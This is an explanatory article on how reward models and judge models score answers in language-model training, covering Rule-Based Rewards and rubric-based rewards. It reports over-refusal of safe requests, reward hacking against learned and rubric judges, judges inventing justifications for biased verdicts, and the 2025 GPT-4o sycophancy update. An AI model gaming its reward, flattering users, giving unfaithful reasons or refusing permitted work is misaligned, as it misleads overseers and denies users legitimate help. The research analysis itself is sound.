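# Writing explicit, auditable criteria into reward models and judge models

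## How learned judges score answers, and what a rule about reasons would require

A reward model is a machine-learning system that takes a question and an answer and returns a number meant to measure how good the answer is. A judge model is a language model that reads one answer, or two competing ones, and writes a verdict, usually with a justification. AI developers use both to train other language models, since people cannot grade every answer that a model produces during training. The training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

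Developers generally think that accuracy should count in such a score, and that an answer's length, typography and author's name should not. They can write these views down, but whether the text affects the scores depends on where the scores come from.

### Learning a score from comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its early InstructGPT models, describes the basic method. About 40 contractors did the labelling. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine answers yield 36. The researchers then took a language model, removed the final layer (the part that produces words) and trained the rest to output a single number, r(x,y), for a prompt x and an answer y.

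To fit such a number to people's choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer y1 to answer y2 as

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any gap in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training then minimises, on average over all the pairs, the loss

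−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer that the labeller chose and y⁻ the one that the labeller rejected. The loss is small when the chosen answer already scores far above the other, and large when the order is wrong. Each update widens the gap in the labeller's direction, most of all for choices that the model had rated improbable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. Only the differences matter. Add 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt and no probability changes, so a score of 3.0 means nothing on its own.

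The label records which answer won, but not why. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that a labeller may pick a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or favour a wrong answer because it sounds confident. The reward model has to infer a pattern that accounts for such choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, and that collecting more comparisons does not solve this problem.

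In 2022, OpenAI's researchers gave labellers detailed written instructions for each task. But the instructions could affect the reward model only through the labellers' choices, and the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The instructions also changed during the project. Labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said were the qualities they really cared about.

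### Judge models

A judge model is an existing language model that a developer prompts for a verdict, so it needs no training comparisons of its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which made the method popular, describes three ways to use a judge: comparing two answers, grading a single answer, or grading an answer against a reference solution. The paper lists as an advantage that the judge supplies an explanation along with the score.

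For anyone who wants to write rules, the important difference between reward models and judge models is where the criteria are. In a reward model, they are spread across numerical parameters. In a judge model, at least some are in the prompt, where a developer can change them quickly. They may take the form of a written policy (rules for the judge to apply) or a rubric (a list of criteria, often with weights). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a standard judge prompt that includes an instruction to ignore length. If the judge grades each criterion separately, the grades must then be combined into one score, a step called aggregation. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write this as a weighted sum.

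According to *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, reward models draw on human judgments at enormous scale but pick up unintended biases, while a judge model's rubrics are readable and steerable "by construction" but only loosely fitted to what people prefer. The rubrics are plainly readable, but it is more doubtful that they are steerable, because the prompt has to compete with dispositions from the judge model's earlier training.

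### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning connects the scorer to the trained model. The trained model writes answers, the scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the trained model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so the algorithm maximises

the average of r(x,y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

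KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the known solution, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis, the ideal trained model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Because the score is in the exponent, when β is small, training strongly favours an answer that scores only slightly higher than another.

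This procedure measures quality only through r, so when the two differ, it optimizes r. The result is reward hacking, in which the trained model raises its score without doing what the designers meant to reward, even if it has no intention to cheat. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, especially if the reward model was trained on few comparisons. The problem gets worse as the trained model's answers become less like those in the reward model's training data.

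### A worked example

Take a reward model simple enough to write out in full:

r = 2 × correct + 0.5 × (words ÷ 100),

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Real reward models can have billions of parameters and no such tidy formula, but the arithmetic is instructive. Quite respectable labellers could produce it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a coefficient of 2 fits people who pick the right answer over a wrong one of equal length 88% of the time. A coefficient of 0.5 fits people who, faced with two equally correct answers, pick the one that is 100 words longer 62% of the time. Neither habit looks alarming. The scores come out as follows.

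| | 100 words | 600 words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The long wrong answer outscores the short correct one by 0.5, so the reward model predicts that a labeller would prefer it with probability σ(0.5), about 0.62. Being correct adds exactly as much to the score as 400 words of padding. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either answer and is then trained against this score. With β at 1, the ideal trained model gives the long wrong answer 1.65 times as often as the short correct one. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 148. An answer that is both correct and long scores highest, but a model that can't produce the correct answer can still raise its score by padding.

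If the developer publishes a document with the instruction "ignore length", every number in the table stays the same, because the function's only inputs are a prompt and an answer. To change the scores, someone would have to change the training data, the formula or the parameters.

Learned judges respond to length, though no longer all in the same direction. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded them with rephrased copies of their own items. Of the three judge models they tested, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version better 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) made a similar comparison with five judges released in 2024 and 2025, scoring their bias from −1 (always prefers the shorter answer) to +1 (always prefers the longer). Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while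 GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers, at −0.12. Formatting affected most of the judges more than length did, and four of the five strongly favoured an answer in markdown over the same content in plain prose.

Reward models show a similar split. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five on school mathematics problems and found a significant length effect in every one. An older model favoured wordy correct answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalised wordiness so heavily that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. In the terms of the example, the developers had pushed the 0.5 below zero, so someone who knew only that they meant to neutralise length would have predicted the models' scoring incorrectly.

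For any scorer, we can ask whether anyone has written the rule down, whether the scores follow it, and whether someone without the developer's access can tell if they do. In the example, the rule is written down but the scores don't follow it, and an outsider can easily tell only because the formula is given here.

A judge model at least receives the rule as an input, so the second question is open. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* by rewriting the definition of "unsafe" in the prompts of 13 judge models and counting how many verdicts changed. The judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training, even when the prompt contradicted it. Explanations of unfamiliar slang did improve their verdicts, which suggests that prompt text has more effect when it supplies knowledge the model lacks.

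### What it takes for a rule to bind

A permitted reason is a feature of an answer that the rules allow to affect its score, and a forbidden reason is one that must not affect it. The same feature can be either, depending on the criterion. Tone is central to politeness but irrelevant to whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A rule binds a scorer when the scores depend on what the rule permits and not on what it forbids.

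Both halves of that definition are necessary, because a judge that gave every answer the same grade would never respond to length but would be useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. S is the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and R is the share of relevant edits that change it. The paper proves that neither number constrains the other, so R cannot be inferred from S. The judges were tested on scientific claims. An irrelevant edit might alter the register or the order of clauses, while a relevant one might turn "may improve performance" in one river basin into an improvement in all basins. Across seven judges, each set to keep its verdict on at least 90% of irrelevant edits, S averaged 0.945 and R only 0.319. Most studies of judge bias measure only S, on which these judges score very well.

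Each of those edits is a counterfactual test. It changes one feature of an answer and holds the rest fixed to see whether the score changes. In the worked example, padding the correct answer from 100 to 600 words raises its score from 2.5 to 5.0, so the score depends on length, which the rule forbids. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one of the same length lowers the score by 2, so the score also depends on correctness, which the rule permits. The first result alone shows that the rule does not constrain the judge.

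Holding the rest fixed is hard in practice. Fein and colleagues used mathematics because answers can be lengthened from an average of 171 words to 477 and remain correct, whereas lengthening an essay usually adds content. Someone also has to decide whether an edit should change the verdict. Chen and colleagues left that decision to human annotators, reasoning that relying on a model's opinion would make the test circular.

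A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a forbidden one. (Writers on reward hacking also use "proxy" for the whole learned score, which stands in for true quality.) Suppose a rule forbids credit for length but permits it for each supporting point. Long answers tend to contain more points, so the scorer will still favour them, even though it will pass a test that adds empty padding. This does not obviously break the rule. Soumik's five judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated copy of it, and a ban on length should not prevent that. A rule about reasons therefore has to specify how much a forbidden feature may affect the score through permitted ones, which "ignore length" alone does not do.

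Suppressing the forbidden feature directly can move the problem elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model, with a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. The answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Training without the penalty caused neither problem. An auditor who checked the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers could miss this damage, because it appears only in the new answers the trained model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can distinguish a real correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set. They recommend testing on answers from the trained model and tracking several features at once. None of the 30 correction methods they surveyed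 was published with the necessary evidence.

### Asking for reasons

A judge model's stated reasons are what it writes to justify its verdict, including any step-by-step reasoning that comes before it. They are faithful when they name what produced the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) offers a workable standard. If an irrelevant label is attached to an answer, for instance that an expert wrote it, a faithful judge will either ignore the label or say that the label changed its verdict. Whether a judge's reasons are faithful is a separate question from whether a rule binds its verdict, since a judge might break a rule and say so, or follow the rule and give a false account of how it reached its verdict. Zheng and colleagues took the explanations as a sign that judge models are interpretable, but *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes judges without explicit criteria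 as prone to inventing critiques to justify a biased verdict.

Someone reviewing a human examiner's marks can ask for the reasons, question the weak ones, and compare the marks given to similar scripts. The first two are impossible with a reward model, which returns only a number. They are possible with a judge model but of uncertain value, because its reply to a follow-up question is more generated text, which may have little to do with the computation behind the verdict. Human explanations can mislead too, and some laws require explanations of automated decisions regardless. Comparison carries over best. A reviewer can resubmit the same answer with a single change, as often as necessary, to a scorer that has no memory of earlier attempts, which would be impractical with a human examiner. But the reviewer needs access to the scorer and has to think of the right feature to vary, since testing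 only for length will not reveal that a judge was responding to markdown.

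## OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards: small rules combined by a formula

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards method, published in 2024, puts much of the rule in a short formula that a person can read, instead of in a reward model's parameters or a judge model's prompt. A language model answers small yes-or-no questions about a response, and the formula turns the results into points. OpenAI developed the method in response to two attempts from 2022 to train models from written rules.

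### Sparrow and Constitutional AI

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow 23 rules, including bans on threatening statements and financial advice. They showed a paid rater one rule, asked the rater to talk the agent into breaking it, and then asked whether the agent had broken it. They used these labels to train a rule model, which takes a dialogue and a rule's text and returns the probability that the agent broke the rule. A separate preference model, trained on raters' choices between answers, measured general quality. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward was mainly the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, each rescaled so that neither dominated just because of its units.

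The rule model took the text of each rule as input, but it had to learn from examples what counts as financial advice, and the raters who supplied the examples did not always agree. The preference model had no rules. When the researchers trained the agent on its score alone, people liked the answers much more, but the agent broke the rules more often. The finished Sparrow still broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. One explanation Glaese and colleagues suggest is that many of the preference model's raters had never done the rule task and may have picked rule-breaking answers without knowing it.

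*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced human labels about harm with a language model's. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each pair of answers. Under one principle, the model chooses the answer that is less harmful and more like what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers gave the model the conversation, the principle and the two answers, labeled A and B, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They produced 182,831 comparisons this way, added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the mixture. They then used its scores for reinforcement learning.

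This left the language model to judge what counts as harm and what a wise person would say about it. The preference model never received the principles as input, so the constitution could affect its scores only through the labels, as with the instructions to InstructGPT's labellers. When trained too much, the resulting models became harsh or added stock reassurance ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

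In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" gives the model too much discretion for a commercial product. They also argue that rules lose detail when developers turn them into comparisons. Human labels have the same weakness. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

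An omission in the instructions to annotators caused a worse failure. The researchers had asked them to collect varied answers to each request, but had not said how often a safe request should come with a badly rated refusal. Only a third of the data for safe requests included one, so the reward model's data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The model trained on the reward model's scores refused every safe request in the evaluation set, even though safety comparisons made up only about 1% of that data.

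### From a written policy to a number

The method starts with two written policies. A content policy sorts requests in four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) into categories, and a behaviour policy assigns each category one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, meant for people who may be at risk of self-harm, also acknowledges the user's emotional state. The third type is compliance, which applies to everything else, including requests that only mention harmful material, such as classifying a hateful sentence.

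The researchers then wrote 21 propositions, each a true-or-false statement about an answer. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's values, and that it contains disallowed content. They had noticed that language models are more accurate when answering one narrow question than when applying a long policy all at once.

For each response type, a rule sorts responses into ranked classes, from "ideal" down to "disallowed", based on which propositions are true of them. The same proposition can count for or against a response depending on the type, so encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one. These rules apply to every request of a given type, whereas some later methods write a separate checklist for each prompt.

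A language model, the grader, reads the conversation with a prompt about one proposition and answers yes or no. The method uses the probability of "yes" as the grade, so a borderline case can score 0.6. It also estimates how likely the response is to belong to each of five classes by multiplying the relevant grades and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For a hard refusal, this gives 20 numbers, 15 for propositions and five for classes. Soft refusals have 23 and compliant responses have 18.

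The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

R_total(p,c) = R_rm(p,c) + w₁φ₁(p,c) + w₂φ₂(p,c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p,c).

Each φ is one of the grades and each w is its weight. R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI trained on human comparisons of helpfulness alone.

To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the disallowed content. Whenever the policy ranks answer a above answer b, the fit tries to reduce

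max(0, 1 + R_total(p,b) − R_total(p,a)).

This quantity, called a hinge loss, is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1, and grows as the lead shrinks or reverses. The totals include the ordinary reward model's score, so the fitted weights depend on how much correction that model needs. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category appear to be enough.

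### One refusal, with numbers

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. The table uses four propositions instead of the full set, and all its numbers are invented. Each proposition's weight is in its column heading.

| Answer | Apologises (+0.5) | Refuses (+1.5) | Judgmental (−1.5) | Disallowed content (−3) | Rule score | Ordinary reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
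| Refusal with a lecture | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Bomb instructions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −2.7 | 2.0 | −0.7 |

The rule score for the brief refusal is 0.5 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.8. The ordinary reward model alone would rank the three answers in exactly the wrong order, and the rules reverse that order. But the brief refusal leads the lecture by only 0.8, so the hinge loss for that pair is 0.2. Changing the weight on "judgmental" from −1.5 to −1.75 raises the lead to 1 and reduces the loss to zero. A developer who dislikes lectures could make the same change by hand.

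Suppose that an answer apologises, says that it can't help, and gives the instructions anyway, and that its grades are 0.9, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.9. With the revised weights and the same 2.0 from the ordinary reward model, its total is about 1.08, while the lecture now gets about 0.98. The dangerous answer scores higher because its points for politeness offset part of the penalty for the harm, which can happen with any plain weighted sum. The class grades reduce this problem because they are products. The grade for "ideal" falls sharply when a single necessary condition fails, and the fitted weights can reward the combination instead of its parts.

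### The experiments

Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size. They trained one on helpfulness data alone, one with human safety ratings added (after repairing the data that caused the blanket refusals), and one with Rule-Based Rewards. Researchers on the team who knew the policies well assessed the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The test had 283 requests that the models should answer and 70 that called for a hard refusal.

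| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, 2ab ÷ (a + b), so it is high only when both are high. The model trained on human ratings had a lower F1 because it refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the rule-trained model. In one published example, the model trained on human ratings declined to discuss how to steal a base in baseball.

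The F1 result of 97.1 against 91.7 is less impressive than it looks, because the model with no safety training scored 95.8 and the standard errors are 0.7 to 1.3 points. F1 also weights needless refusals and harmful answers equally. A developer who considers harmful answers worse could reasonably prefer the human-ratings model, which produced no disallowed content in this test.

The models differed more on harder prompts. Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier, rated their answers to 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's answers safe, compared with 95.2% for the rule-trained model and 98.8% for the human-ratings model. The rule-trained model achieved most of the human-ratings model's safety gain with far fewer needless refusals. Scores on four tests of general ability stayed about the same.

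The rule-trained model needed little new human labelling. The researchers labelled 518 answers themselves to tune the grader's prompts, while Sparrow had needed more than 14,000 annotated conversations. A model trained on human safety ratings, also limited to 518 answers, did slightly worse on both measures than the one trained on all the ratings. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets. People also wrote the policies, revised the prompts by hand and supplied the comparisons used to train the ordinary reward model.

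The researchers varied the recipe on medium-sized models, which used about 0.5% of the large model's computing power:

- Larger graders led to fewer needless refusals, while safety stayed about constant.
- Training on model-written ideal answers, without the rule score, improved safety only moderately. Using the rule score without those ideal answers produced a safe model that refused too much.
- Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points.
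- Dropping the ordinary reward model's score on safety-related prompts made needless refusals slightly more common.
- Simple hand-set weights, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for a disallowed one, generally led to more refusals than fitted weights. Multiplying them by ten gave a model about as safe as the one trained on human ratings, with fewer needless refusals.

### How far the rules control the score

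The experiment with hand-set weights is good evidence that the readable part of the system affects the trained model's behaviour, which changed when the researchers changed a few visible numbers. Nobody could make the same kind of change to the InstructGPT reward model, because no single parameter in it represents being judgmental.

The weights set how much each grade counts, but what a grade measures depends on another learned model, the grader. On the 518 labelled answers, the largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average, a medium one 74.8% and the smallest 43.8%. The largest grader's accuracy ranged from 99.6% on threatening language to 82.9% on whether an answer fully complied with the request. These figures may overstate accuracy, since the researchers tuned the prompts on the same answers. Accuracy also doesn't show why a grader gave a particular grade. A grader that mistook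 curtness for a judgmental tone could still be right most of the time, and detecting the error would take a counterfactual test that compares its grades for shorter and longer wordings of the same refusal.

The fit can also hide a bad grader. With the smallest grader, the combined reward placed a worse answer above the ideal hard refusal in only 5.2% of comparisons, even though the grader's yes-or-no answers were wrong more often than right. The fit can use any grades that differ between good and bad answers, whether or not they are correct, so a low ranking error doesn't prove that the "apology" grade tracks apologies. On requests that deserved compliance, the ranking error was 32.7% with the same grader and 1.5% with the largest. The researchers also used the rule graders, along with other filters, to check that each model-written answer had its intended traits, so some of the agreement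 between rules and rankings is built in.

Before the rules apply, an automatic system has to decide which type of response a request calls for. Human labels matched its own for 85% of the requests it marked as safe to answer. If it mislabels a request, the rules can all work correctly and still reward the wrong response, such as a polite refusal of a harmless question.

The biggest gap is that no rule constrains the ordinary reward model in the sum. If it favours long answers or markdown, that preference carries into the total. This is partly by design. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company tuned the rules to enforce safety preferences without changing the final score more than necessary, so that the ordinary reward model could still guide things like writing style. The hinge loss has this effect because it falls to zero once the better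 answer leads by 1.

But the fit secures that lead only on the answers used to fit the weights, and reinforcement learning then searches for new ones. Every grade lies between 0 and 1, which limits what the rules can contribute. In the worked example, with the revised weights, the rule score must lie between −4.75 and 2. The ordinary reward model's score has no such limits. Suppose the trained model finds a way of writing the bomb instructions that raises their ordinary score from 2 to 5. Their total is now 2.3, which beats the brief refusal's total of just under 2, even though the grader has made no new mistake and the weights are the same.

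Rule-Based Rewards therefore influence the total without binding it, in the sense of binding used here. The published results don't show how often the ordinary reward model outweighed the rules, because a harmful answer could equally come from a grading error. They do suggest that the rules could have had tighter control without much loss, since removing the ordinary reward model on safety prompts did little damage. But refusals are an easy case. Mu and colleagues concede that it would be much harder to write propositions for a good essay, and there the reward would have to come mostly from the ordinary reward model.

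OpenAI later had a public failure of this general kind when, on April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not identify that signal, so the episode is not evidence about Rule-Based Rewards in particular, but it shows that adding one reward can weaken the effect of another.

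Outsiders can check only part of the 2024 system. OpenAI released code, grading prompts and sample data, so anyone can read the propositions and fit weights for their own model. But recomputing a real score would also require OpenAI's grader and its ordinary reward model. The published content policy is also a simplified example that, according to the paper, does not reflect any real policy.

### From adding to multiplying

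Multiplying the scores is one way to keep helpfulness from offsetting harm. Sparrow already used a weak form of this when it chose among several finished answers. It multiplied each answer's preference score by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the answer followed each rule. With 23 rules, an answer with a 0.01 probability of following one rule and a probability of 1 of following each of the others still has a geometric mean of 0.82.

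For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, used a simpler product during training:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A response that seriously breaches the written policy gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A refusal that explains itself and offers safe alternatives can count as helpful, so a model can still earn reward when it receives a dangerous request. The method builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI technique that trains models to reason about written policies before they answer.

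Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a serious safety breach, provided that the safety score is right. In borderline cases, helpfulness can still offset a lower safety score. An answer with a helpfulness of 1.0 and a safety of 0.7 scores 0.7, more than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.6. The formula also gives an auditor less information than the 2024 method, which graded each proposition separately. It uses a single safety score, and an auditor cannot tell from a value of 0.4 which part of the policy the answer broke.

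Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with two models that differed only in their safety training. The new training made answers safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones. It changed the example answers the model was trained on as well as the reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of multiplying.

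OpenAI said in 2024 that it had used Rule-Based Rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to continue. A year later, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* described them as a method developed for GPT-4 and presented safe-completion training as the next step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) each have a section on safe completions, but the name alone does not establish that the 2025 formula is still in use.

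## Rubrics as Rewards: a written checklist as the training target

OpenAI could apply the same 21 propositions to every request because refusals are much alike, but the criteria for a good answer to a medical question depend on the question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each prompt its own checklist and trained a model using a judge model's grades against that checklist as the reward. Other researchers soon adopted the method, and by 2026 several groups had studied what a model learns from long training against such a checklist.

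### Who writes the checklist

A language model writes the rubric for each prompt before training begins. It receives the question and a reference answer, which stands in for an expert's guidance, and lists between 7 and 20 criteria (7.5 on average) that a judge can mark as met or unmet. It labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A Pitfall criterion describes a common or dangerous mistake, and an answer earns the points by avoiding it. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini wrote them for about as many science prompts.

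One published medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two Essential criteria, applying the formula and recommending about 150. Three more are Important: explaining why the first dose is only partial, showing the calculation, and using the patient's data. Interpreting the base deficit is Optional, and the pitfall is failing to mention the risks of overcorrection.

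A less reassuring published example is a science question about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word is apparently a garbling of "emulsifiers", and the reference answer is a single sentence about boric acid that doesn't mention them. The rubric still includes a criterion, labelled Important, for explaining what immulcifiers do. An answer that said the word has no meaning could score lower on that criterion than one that treated it as real.

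### Explicit and implicit aggregation

In explicit aggregation, the judge grades each criterion separately and a formula combines the grades:

score = Σwⱼcⱼ ÷ Σwⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, an answer that fails only the second criterion scores 6/9, or about 0.67. OpenAI had fitted its weights to ranked examples, but Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand, at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

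These weights make the bicarbonate rubric worth 5.3 points. An answer that recommends 400 milliequivalents but does everything else well loses one Essential criterion and scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A short answer that recommends 150 and explains the danger of going faster, but shows no working, meets the criteria for the dose, the explanation and the pitfall. It scores only 2.6/5.3, or 0.49, though a doctor would surely prefer it to the first answer.

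In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including its labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The researchers then rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can treat a wrong dose as disqualifying.

With explicit aggregation, an auditor can check each grade and recompute the sum. If the 400-milliequivalent answer gets 0.81, the auditor can see which grades produced that score. A single rating of 7 hides this, as GPT-5's single safety score did. The judge may also have based the rating on something outside the rubric, such as length, and the auditor would need counterfactual tests to find out. Gunjal and colleagues say that explicit weights are easier to interpret but hard to tune, and that fixed sums "can be brittle".

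### The first results

The trained model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score, divided the result by the group's standard deviation, and made answers with a positive result more likely. Because of the division, a tiny lead can count as much when the group's scores are close together as a large lead does when they are spread out.

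The researchers tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall. A model trained with it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than using prompt-specific criteria.

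The researchers also trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other prompts from it. The model trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%, one whose judge saw a reference answer scored 31.7%, and one trained with rubrics written with the help of a reference answer scored 35.9%. About two-thirds of the improvement over plain ratings therefore came with the reference answer alone. In another comparison, the rubrics' labels and pitfalls made little difference. The score was 37.2% with the full rubrics, 37.2% without the pitfalls and 38.8% without the labels. Removing the labels did not lower the score, even though someone reading the rubrics to learn the developer's priorities would look at them first.

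GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so a model that had learned what this particular judge scores highly would also have done well on the test. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which largely avoids this problem because it has fixed answers.

### Long training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked for this by adding a second judge that played no part in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to other medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but at about step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. If the stronger judge had only been stricter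 by a constant amount, its scores would have been lower throughout but would have kept rising with GPT-4o-mini's.

To counter this, the researchers left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. This reduced the fall in science from 21.5 points to 18.0 when they left out 30%, and to 16.4 when they left out 50%. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the same kind of divergence by giving a judge known biases.

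A widening gap could mean that the judge is misapplying the rubric, or that the rubric is wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two causes. They measured the judge's mistakes by counting how many of the criteria it had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They passed a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, treated an implied claim as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one.

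The researchers then tested the rubric itself, using the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

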